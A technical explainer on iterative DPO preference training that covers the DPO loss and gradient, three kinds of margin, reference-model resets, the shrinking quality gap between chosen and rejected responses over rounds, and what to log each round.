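# Keeping preference pairs informative as a language model improves over rounds of alignment training

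## The training loop, the DPO loss and three kinds of margin

Preference training follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text. It is meant to make responses that people judge good more probable and responses that they judge poor less probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. People can choose between the responses, but developers often use a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, or a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge.

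Many developers repeat the process in rounds. In each round the current policy writes several responses to every prompt, a judge scores them, and the developers train the policy on pairs built from those scores. Responses from the current policy are called on-policy, and those from an older or different model are called off-policy. The main advantage of working in rounds is that on-policy pairs expose the mistakes the model makes now. But as the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, and its responses to a prompt can become more similar in quality. A pair of such responses may teach the model little, or teach it something other than quality.

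For the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", the policy might early in training write one response that gives the right cause (starch in the crumb recrystallises faster in the cold) and another that gives dry air as the cause and recommends leaving the loaf unwrapped. Almost any judge would rank the two correctly, and training on the pair moves probability towards the right explanation. Some rounds later, both responses give the right cause and recommend the freezer, and one is forty words longer and ends with a tip about toasting. The judge still scores one higher, but the ranking may now reflect length or chance.

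*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such a pair. A user proposes a game of taking turns writing sentences. Both responses accept and ask for the first sentence, and the reward model scores them 13.7 and 13.0. Part of the similarity comes from on-policy sampling itself, at any stage of training. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared responses a model had written itself with responses from outside models, and found the self-written ones much more similar to each other. They argue that such responses are harder for a reward model to rank. How much further the scores converge over successive rounds is a separate empirical question.

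### One round of training

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of the loop. The team first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on human-written examples. The resulting model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response from 0 to 5 three times, and the team averaged the three scores. The response with the highest average became the chosen one and the response with the lowest became the rejected one. If the two averages were equal, the team discarded the pair. This gave 3,964 pairs for the first round of preference training. The model trained in that round wrote and scored the responses for the next, which used 6,942 pairs.

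On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% before the first of these rounds to 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. But the supply of pairs depended heavily on the judge. In a variant whose starting model had seen no examples of how to judge, some scores were in an unusable format and the rest mostly converged on 4. The same number of prompts yielded only 541 pairs for one round and 429 for the next.

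A judge that only marks responses right or wrong has the same limit. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They paired a correct attempt, as the chosen response, with an incorrect one, as the rejected response. Roughly half of the problems in each batch produced no pair because the attempts were all correct or all incorrect.

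A round can be any length. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. Their settings ranged from offline training, where the original model generates all the responses before training starts, to online training, where the latest model generates them at every step. They measured performance on general instructions by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for model judges' tendency to favour long answers.

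| Response-writing model refreshed | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| Every step (online) | 83.1% |

Refreshing less often than every step still gave nearly all of the gain over offline training. On the mathematics benchmark Math500, refreshing every 100 steps gave an accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 53.7% for offline training.

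### From scores to the DPO loss

The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B to the same prompt have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 0.2 gives 55%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. To fit a reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the preferences in their data.

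Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits such a reward model to human comparisons. It then trains the policy by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from that reward model, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

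$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the best policy for this objective has a known form:

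$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It is the reference model with each response made more or less probable according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone. For one pair, with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

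$$\ell = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right].$$

$z$ is the implicit margin. It is positive when the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is larger for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

### The gradient for one pair

The gradient of this loss shows how much a pair can change the model. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The derivative of $z$ with respect to the model's parameters is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities; the reference terms drop out because the reference model is frozen. A training step moves against the gradient, so the pair pushes the parameters by an amount proportional to

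$$\beta \;\times\; \sigma(-z) \;\times\; \big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big].$$

The middle factor is the weight of the pair. It is 0.5 when the implicit margin is zero, 0.12 when the margin is 2 and 0.02 when the margin is 4. When the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs in the wrong order and almost no weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

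The factor $\beta$ appears twice in the DPO gradient, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out for a range of related losses. It multiplies the whole step and also sits inside the sigmoid. Lowering $\beta$ therefore makes each step smaller and keeps the pairs' weights near one half for longer. In IPO, a variant with a squared loss, the gradient at zero margin has size $1/\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ makes the step larger instead.

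The bracket gives the direction of the update, which depends on what the two responses have in common. A response's log-probability is a sum over its words, so an identical opening contributes the same gradient to both terms and cancels exactly. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list and the correct code is `max(xs)`. The wrong answer `min(xs)` differs on the main point, because it returns the smallest number instead of the largest. The wrong answer `max(0, max(xs))` finds the maximum and fails only when every number is negative. In the simplified model of DPO that Cai and colleagues analyse, an update on this second pair acts almost only on the mistaken lower bound of zero.

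The weight is only one factor in the gradient, as measurements by Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *LSC-DPO* show. They call the weight the "learning signal" and find that it falls during ordinary DPO runs before levelling off. They also tracked $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, which has its maximum of 0.25 at zero margin. Its average fell from 0.250 in the first 83 steps to 0.237 in the rest of the run, about what would result if every pair's weight had dropped from 0.50 to 0.39. Over the same period, the average size of the gradient tripled, from about 30 to 90. Because $\beta$ was constant, the growth must have come from the direction term, either because individual directions grew longer or because they agreed more from pair to pair. A falling weight therefore shows that the loss has become less sensitive to a pair, but not, by itself, that the model has stopped changing.

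### Reward gap, implicit margin and response distance

Papers on preference data use "margin" for several quantities, which causes much of the disagreement over whether large or small margins are better. Three of these quantities need separate names.

- The **reward gap** is the difference in quality score between the chosen and the rejected response, according to a judge outside the policy.
- The **implicit margin** is the quantity $z$ in the DPO loss. It describes how far training has moved the policy on this pair, relative to the reference model.
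- The **response distance** is how different the two responses are as texts, or in the model's internal representation, whatever their quality.

The DPO loss does not include the reward gap. The judge's scores only determine which response is the chosen one, so a pair with a gap of 6.9 and a pair with a gap of 0.7 have the same loss if their implicit margins are equal.

A pair can score high on one of these measures and low on another. The table compares Cai and colleagues' second programming pair with three pairs that Huang and colleagues took from a public dataset. The distances are rough estimates based on reading the texts.

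| Chosen / rejected | Reward gap | Implicit margin | Response distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False", with a reason / a bare "1" (is Tabasco the same as hot sauce?) | 6.9 | 6.3 | large |
| Two ways of agreeing to play a game | 0.7 | −0.8 | small |
| "Impis" / "No answer" (what are Zulu soldiers called?) | 6.2 | −5.5 | large |
| `max(xs)` / `max(0, max(xs))` | full: one correct, one wrong | 0 if policy and reference model are identical | small |

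The Zulu pair is mislabelled, which shows that a large reward gap does not guarantee a correct label. The prompt asks for "No answer" if a film summary does not contain the information, and this one does not. The reward model gave 11.2 to "Impis" and 5.0 to the correct response, while the policy's own probabilities favoured the correct one.

Huang and colleagues report that earlier work had recommended both pairs with large reward gaps and pairs with small implicit margins. The two recommendations are compatible, though they look contradictory if both quantities are called "margin". Huang and colleagues combine them by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the reward gap. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, instead prefer pairs in which both are large. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, they found only a weak correlation between the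 two quantities, and some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative reward gaps. A pair with a wide gap under one reward model could also be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark accuracy, so a reward gap means little unless the reward model is named.

The term "implicit margin" refers to different calculations in these two papers. Deng and colleagues compute it from a small model first trained with DPO on a sample of the data. Huang and colleagues start from a policy that is identical to its reference model. The DPO margin is always zero for such a policy, so they instead use the average log-probability per word, a measure from a related method called SimPO. The −5.5 for the Zulu pair is on that scale. The two selection rules therefore disagree partly because they use different measures, and their results do not establish which size of DPO margin is best.

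The evidence favours using a separate reward model as the judge, although using the policy's own implicit reward would remove the need for a second model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preference data. They were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on prompts or responses from other sources the implicit version was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less at worst. Training in rounds causes this kind of shift because the responses change whenever the policy does. When Lin and colleagues ran two rounds with a small Gemma model, the separate reward model led to a length-controlled win rate of 13.9% and the implicit one to 11.1%. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also found separate preference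 models more accurate on newly generated responses, and they attribute much of the advantage of training in rounds over a single offline pass to these models.

### Resetting the reference model

At the start of a new round, developers can keep the original reference model or replace it with the current policy. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes replacement as typical, and Shen and colleagues' training loop does this. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original model in some runs and replaced it in others.

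If the policy and the reference model are identical, both log-ratios in the DPO loss are zero, so every pair has an implicit margin of zero and a weight of one half. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) also describes this starting condition. It holds whenever the two models match, even if the reference model is not new. One of the set-ups in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) restarts the policy from the original model in every cycle and uses that same model as the reference, so its margins also begin at zero.

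With a fixed reference model, margins carry over from earlier rounds, even for pairs the policy has never seen. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and earlier rounds have raised the log-probability of a new chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 15. The implicit margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the pair enters the round with a weight of 0.12. Resetting the reference model would have given it a weight of 0.5, about four times as much. If earlier training generalises well, many new pairs will resemble this one, and the round will begin with small updates. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which concerns models that read images as well as text, argues that when the original reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability, the margin can grow so large that the gradient vanishes, and that updating the reference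 model keeps margins moderate.

But the carried-over margins are also informative, because they give low weight to what the policy has already learned and high weight to pairs on which the policy and the judge disagree. The disagreement may be the policy's mistake, in which case the high weight is useful, but it may equally be the judge's. A mislabelled pair like the Zulu one would have a weight of 0.996 at a DPO margin of −5.5, and a reset would cut that to 0.5.

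After a reset, the penalty also holds the policy near the previous round's model instead of the original model $\pi_0$. By the closed form above, if each of $T$ rounds reached its optimum under the same reward, the final policy would be proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{Tr/\beta}$. A single round would reach the same policy with $\beta$ divided by $T$. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, but the policy drifts in the same direction, and *TPMM-DPO* warns that whatever one round learned from wrong labels becomes part of the next round's reference model. Resetting the reference therefore keeps the pairs' gradient weights higher but ties the policy less closely to the original model.

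A reset also does not restore any quality difference between the responses. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.2, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula will mislabel the pair 45% of the time. After a reset, that pair starts the round with the same weight as a pair whose rewards differ by 6.

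## Measuring whether pairs lose information from round to round

Pairs with nearly equal true rewards do little harm if they are rare. But if they become more common every round, later rounds will consist largely of near-ties, pairs too close in quality for the judge to order reliably. Records from human raters and automated judges both suggest that the quality gap within pairs does shrink as a model improves. The evidence that this stops learning is much weaker, because models have kept improving while their pairs grew closer.

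### Human ratings across 14 batches

When Meta developed Llama 2-Chat in 2023, its annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected over a million of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches, drawing the responses from newer versions of the model as training went on. Over those batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributed this to the improved models, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses.

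The shift came even though Meta tried to keep the two responses different by sampling them from two variants of the model and varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. But as the model changed, annotators also moved from simple prompts to harder ones, the conversations grew longer, and Meta brought in more annotators. The ratings are good evidence that near-ties became more common, but they don't isolate the cause.

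A rating also predicts how reliable an automated label will be. On Meta's helpfulness test set, its helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The chat model still kept improving over successive versions, possibly because more pairs made up for less informative ones. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356.

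### Drift in the raters' standards

Ratings can also change because the raters change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* using Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for one response, a tie or "both are bad". The team analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed, such as dated versions of GPT-4, so any change in the votes on a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

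| Vote on the same two unchanged models | Average share | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 |
| One response wins | 63.9% | −1.62 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 (indistinguishable from zero) |

The rise in "both are bad" votes persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and when they compared each voter's votes only with that voter's earlier ones. But voters could still tell the models apart. In 2024, the year with most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

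Arena's ties stayed flat while its voters' standards rose, so on a scale like Arena's, a rising tie rate is more likely to reflect a change in the responses than in the raters. Meta's scale had no "both are bad" option, so an annotator who found both responses poor still had to pick one, and would naturally rate it "negligibly better / unsure". If the standards of Meta's annotators had risen as fast as those of Arena's voters, and every additional pair they found poor had gone into that category, it would have grown by about 5.5 percentage points in 14 weeks with no change in the responses. The true figure may be smaller, because Meta's annotators followed written guidelines, while Arena's voters are members of the public who follow their own standards. Rising standards could still explain part of the Llama 2 trend.

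The stable ranking is good for preference training because DPO uses only the rater's choice, but absolute judgments need to be corrected for the shift in standards. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which cut the average rise in a model's "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers can do the same by asking raters to judge a fixed set of old pairs in every round. Without this correction, even large improvements may not show up in raw totals. An average Arena model of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average model of May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

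### A ninefold fall in the score gap

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between chosen and rejected responses. They ran Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, in which the policy judges its own responses, for four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the chosen and rejected responses from every round, so that changes in the policy's judging would not affect the scores.

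The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold. Over the same rounds, the two responses also became more similar in the model's last layer, measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors.

Wang and colleagues argue that this convergence makes the DPO gradient vanish. Their theorem concerns the direction term. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then

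$$\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. The proof treats each response as equivalent to its representation, so that the gradient becomes a smooth function of $h$. Between two points, a smooth function can change by no more than its steepest slope along the line joining them times the distance. That slope is $C$. As the distance goes to zero, so does the direction term, and since a pair's weight is never more than one, the whole update vanishes.

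The theorem proves less than Wang and colleagues conclude from it. It gives only an upper limit on the gradient, and the proof allows $C$ to grow between rounds as the distance falls. The proof also holds the representations fixed while the parameters change, although a real model computes its representations from those parameters. Two different responses also never reach a distance of zero. In the programming example from Cai and colleagues, `max(xs)` and `max(0, max(xs))` are close as texts, so the update acts almost entirely on the mistake.

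Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes, so if the gradients of all pairs shrink together, the steps stay about the same length. Learning would slow if the pairs' updates instead began to cancel each other more.

### Taking rejected responses from the initial model

Wang and colleagues also tried to restore the gap. In their first change, which they call anchored rejection, the current model and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The chosen response is the current model's highest-scoring one, and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of the 14. As the current model improves, the rejected response will more often come from the initial model.

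The second change raises the quality of the chosen response. The team trains a temporary "future" model on the anchored pairs and has it write seven more responses. The best of these replaces the current chosen response if it scores higher. The team then trains the current model on the revised pairs. Each round of the full method requires two DPO runs, so the team ran it for two rounds and the other versions for four.

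The table shows the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after each round, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model started at 5.96%.

| Source of the pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model only | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
| Rejected responses from the initial model where they score lower | 11.61% | 19.69% | 27.20% | 29.06% |
| The same, plus chosen responses from the future model | 19.07% | 29.44% | – | – |

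Anchored rejection raised the final win rate from 19.7% to 29.1%, which was almost all of the improvement. The future model brought it only to 29.4% for the same number of training runs.

The difference between the first two rows grew from 0.6 points in the first round to 10.1 points in the third, which supports the idea that the older model's responses were what helped. A wider choice of rejected responses could also help, because the worst of 14 responses will usually be worse than the worst of seven. But in the first round the current model and the initial model are the same, so the 0.6 points came from the wider choice alone.

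The advantage is smaller after a correction for length. The final length-controlled win rates were 19.9% with the current model only, 25.7% with anchored rejection and 27.9% with the full method. The benefit also varied widely between models. The full method raised the final win rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 18.1% to 35.9%, but that of Llama 3.1 70B only from 32.9% to 33.7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies the improvement from ordinary self-rewarding, so it depends on there being some.

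### Whether the smaller gap stopped learning

The unmodified loop's results are the best evidence against a collapse. Its gap shrank ninefold, yet its win rate rose in every round, by 5.0, 4.7, 1.4 and 2.6 points. The win rates of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B also rose in all four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which started at a 2.9% win rate, made no lasting progress. The other models' results show slower learning at most.

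The size of the fall is also uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini scored the responses on the same coarse five-point scale that the policy used. A response earns one point for relevance, further points for completeness, usefulness and clarity, and the fifth only if it is "impeccably tailored" to the question. No response can score above 5. If the rejected response rises from 3 to 4.8 while the chosen one stays at 5, the measured gap falls tenfold, from 2 to 0.2, even if the chosen response has improved just as much in ways the scale can't measure.

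*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) documents this kind of saturation in a similar loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on the five-point scale often tied, so the team averaged 11 judgments per response to break ties. As training progressed, scores approached the maximum, which made further improvement hard to detect. The judge, which was trained along with the policy, also began to give higher scores. After two rounds of judge training, its mean score for responses written by the starting model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7, purely because the judge had changed. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which did not change during their measurements, so their result is free of this drift, but their scale still has a ceiling.

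The measured gap also depends on which model selects the pair. The policy picked the chosen and rejected responses, and GPT-4o-mini then scored them. If the policy's choices had become random by GPT-4o-mini's standards, the average gap would have fallen to zero even if the candidates still differed as much as before. The ninefold fall may therefore reflect a narrower spread of quality among the candidates, a decline in the policy's ability to pick the best and worst, or both.

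Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that the judge matters. When they replaced the self-judge with AutoJ 13B, an external judge model, the ordinary loop reached a win rate of 28.9%, almost as high as anchored rejection achieved with the self-judge. But the length-controlled win rate was 19.6%, no better than with the self-judge, so the external judge may mainly have encouraged longer responses. Neither the ceiling nor selection errors by GPT-4o-mini's standards affect the similarity measure, but it measures the distance between responses, so a rise in similarity does not show that the difference in quality has gone.

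Other loops have also kept improving. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the length-controlled win rate of a length-corrected self-rewarding baseline rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four rounds, though the last gain was small. A version that also trained the judge reached 39.4%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer loop, covering 15 generations of a Meta social chat model. In week-long user trials, seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch raised engagement over the baseline. Engagement is not the same as quality, and this loop retrained its reward models on fresh human comparisons and combined DPO with other methods. Its results are evidence that further rounds can keep helping when the judge improves along with the policy.

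Weak contrast between responses may have hurt training in one case. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes modernising an older recipe for preference data. The team replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the stronger GPT-4.1 and updated the set of models that wrote the responses. The new data brought no gains and even hurt performance relative to the older dataset. The team suspects that most of those models were now so capable that the chosen and rejected responses differed too little. The data sources changed in a single pass, not over successive rounds, and the explanation is a guess, but the result suggests that a better judge does not make up for a lack of contrast.

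The supply of usable data can also grow as a model improves. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a loop that trains a model to judge responses about images. The share of training data that survived filtering rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round, because a better judge produced more usable judgments. The supply may not grow when a model is learning to write responses, since better responses can make the judge's task harder.

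### Why on-policy batches can become more informative

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They prove that, under certain conditions, each on-policy batch is more informative than the last. The proof depends on coverage, which measures how well the policy's responses represent the kinds of variation that matter for the target policy.

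In the bread example, suppose the policy almost never mentions the freezer. Few pairs will then differ on that point, so the judge's labels will provide almost no information about the value of mentioning it. If the first round makes the policy mention the freezer somewhat more often, many more pairs in the next batch will contain one response that mentions it and one that doesn't, so the new labels will provide more information about that value than the old ones could.

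Kim and colleagues make this precise for a simplified policy that describes each response by a list of numerical features. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of those features among responses from policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the target policy. Coverage is the smallest number $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi).$$

For every combination of features, the target's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the current policy's. A large $C$ means that the policy rarely produces some of the contrasts it needs to learn from.

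Now suppose the policy's parameters are within a distance $r_k$ of the target's after $k$ rounds. With $n$ new pairs, the next distance satisfies roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\propto\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still. The error therefore shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

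In theory, on-policy sampling can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, an offline learner, which samples only from the starting policy, needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. With $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, the offline learner needs a million pairs and the on-policy one needs about 39,000.

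The proof requires an exact preference oracle, meaning a judge that chooses the worse response exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the true rewards. Kim and colleagues note that with any other judge, the policy converges on that judge's preferences. Each batch must also be large enough for the starting coverage. Finally, the target policy's own responses must continue to vary on every feature, so the proof excludes by assumption the kind of convergence that Wang and colleagues describe.

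The experiments fit the theory. On a summarisation task with the small Pythia 1.4B model, on-policy DPO kept improving the model over five rounds, while a model trained repeatedly on the first round's pairs levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three successive on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, while three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%.

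More rounds did not always help. REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward directly and resets its reference model each round, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline, because repeated resets push the policy further towards the highest-scoring responses. A version that corrected for this was still improving in the fifth round. These experiments support training on fresh responses, but they don't show that better coverage caused the gains, because they compare final performance without tracking coverage or the reward gap.

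Both accounts can be true because they concern different properties of a batch. Coverage is the range of differences between responses that the pairs contain, while the reward gap determines how reliably a label identifies the better response in a pair. Early in training, the policy may rarely produce the most useful contrasts, and later rounds add them. Once coverage is good, it has little room to improve, and the remaining errors are small, so each label provides only weak evidence of them.

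Kim and colleagues' analysis predicts this change. The number of pairs needed to reduce the error by a fixed factor is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. This number is high when $r$ is large, because coverage is poor, and it rises again when $r$ is small, because $C$ is close to one and each further halving of the error takes four times as many pairs as the last. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using more samples both early and late in training. If every round uses the same number of pairs, the error should fall quickly at first and then level off at a floor set by the batch size. Wang and colleagues' baseline gained less in its last two rounds than in its first two, but four rounds are too few to show whether it was approaching such a floor.

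### How many pairs a small gap requires

The cost of a small gap is easiest to calculate at the start of a round, when the policy and reference model are identical and every pair has an implicit margin of zero. Let $p$ be the probability that the label is correct and $d$ the direction term for a correctly labelled pair. A correct label pushes the parameters by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}d$. A wrong label pushes them equally far in the opposite direction. The average push is

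$$p\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}d-(1-p)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}d=(2p-1)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}d.$$

For a given $d$, a near-tie therefore moves the model as far as a clear pair does. But the direction is close to random, so most of the movement cancels out over many near-ties.

Suppose $n$ pairs concern the same point, such as whether to mention the freezer, and the errors in their labels are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the wrong labels equal or outnumber the correct ones is at most $e^{-n(2p-1)^2/2}$. The number of pairs needed to reach a given certainty therefore scales as $1/(2p-1)^2$. The table applies this to three reward gaps under the Bradley-Terry formula.

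| True reward gap | Correct labels | $1/(2p-1)^2$ | Pairs sufficient for 95% certainty | Chance that two independent labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 | about 10 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 | about 100 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 | about 2,400 | 50.1% |

For small gaps, $2p-1$ is about half the gap, so the number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A ninefold fall in the gap could require up to 81 times as many pairs. This factor does not apply directly to Wang and colleagues' loop, because scores out of five are not Bradley-Terry rewards. Still, their baseline made steady progress, so either the early rounds had many more pairs than they needed, or the true difference in quality fell by much less than ninefold.

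Meta's figures give a more practical estimate. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the clearest pairs ("significantly better") and 54.7% of the closest ("negligibly better / unsure"). If we take agreement as the chance $p$ that a label is correct, $1/(2p-1)^2$ is 2.7 for the clearest pairs and 113 for the closest. By that measure, one of the clearest pairs is worth about 40 of the closest.

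All of this assumes independent errors, but judges often repeat the same error. Among 100 pairs with a gap of 0.1, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only five on average. If the judge also picks the longer response in 60 of those pairs, longer responses win 20 more pairs than shorter ones. Counted in pairs, the net push towards length is then four times the net push towards quality. Collecting more pairs does not help, because both margins grow in proportion. Filtering out near-ties can help, but only if the judge's scores identify them.

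### What to log in each round

Six measurements, taken in every round, make it possible to distinguish a shrinking gap from a saturated judge or a model that has stopped learning, which no single number can do.

| Measurement | How to take it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-gap distribution | Score every round's pairs with one fixed judge and keep the full distribution | A growing share of gaps near zero, or scores crowded at the top of the scale |
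| Tie rate | Count equal scores, and record "equally good" separately from "both poor" | A rise in "equally good", which points to the responses more than to the raters |
| Judge agreement on repeat | Judge a sample of pairs twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and include the same old pairs in every round | A fall on new pairs only, which suggests near-ties, or on old pairs too, which suggests a change in the judge |
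| Response distance | Compare the two responses as texts and in the representations of one fixed model | A fall along with the reward gap |
| Gradient norm | Record it for single pairs and for the average over a batch | A batch norm that falls relative to the single-pair norm, which means that pairs are cancelling out |
| Held-out quality | Have a second judge, with no part in choosing the pairs, compare responses to unseen prompts, with a correction for length | Whether the model is still improving |

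The agreement rate gives a rough estimate of how many pairs a round needs. If a judge's errors are random and independent, two judgments of the same pair agree with probability $a=p^2+(1-p)^2$, so $2a-1=(2p-1)^2$. An agreement rate of 79% corresponds to the 1.7 in the first row of the earlier table, and a rate of 53% to the 17 in the second. The estimate is too low for a judge with a consistent bias, and useless for a reward model that always returns the same score for the same text. For such a reward model, developers can instead measure agreement with a second, independently trained one.

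Whether to intervene should depend on held-out quality. If the gap is shrinking but the second judge's scores are still improving, training is working and may only need more pairs per round. If quality has levelled off and scores cluster at the top of the scale, a finer scale or direct comparisons between responses are easier fixes to try first. If quality has levelled off and a judge whose scores are not near the top of its scale rates the responses about the same, the candidates have become too alike, and the next round needs a different source of responses.

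## What image and text retrieval research found about choosing negatives

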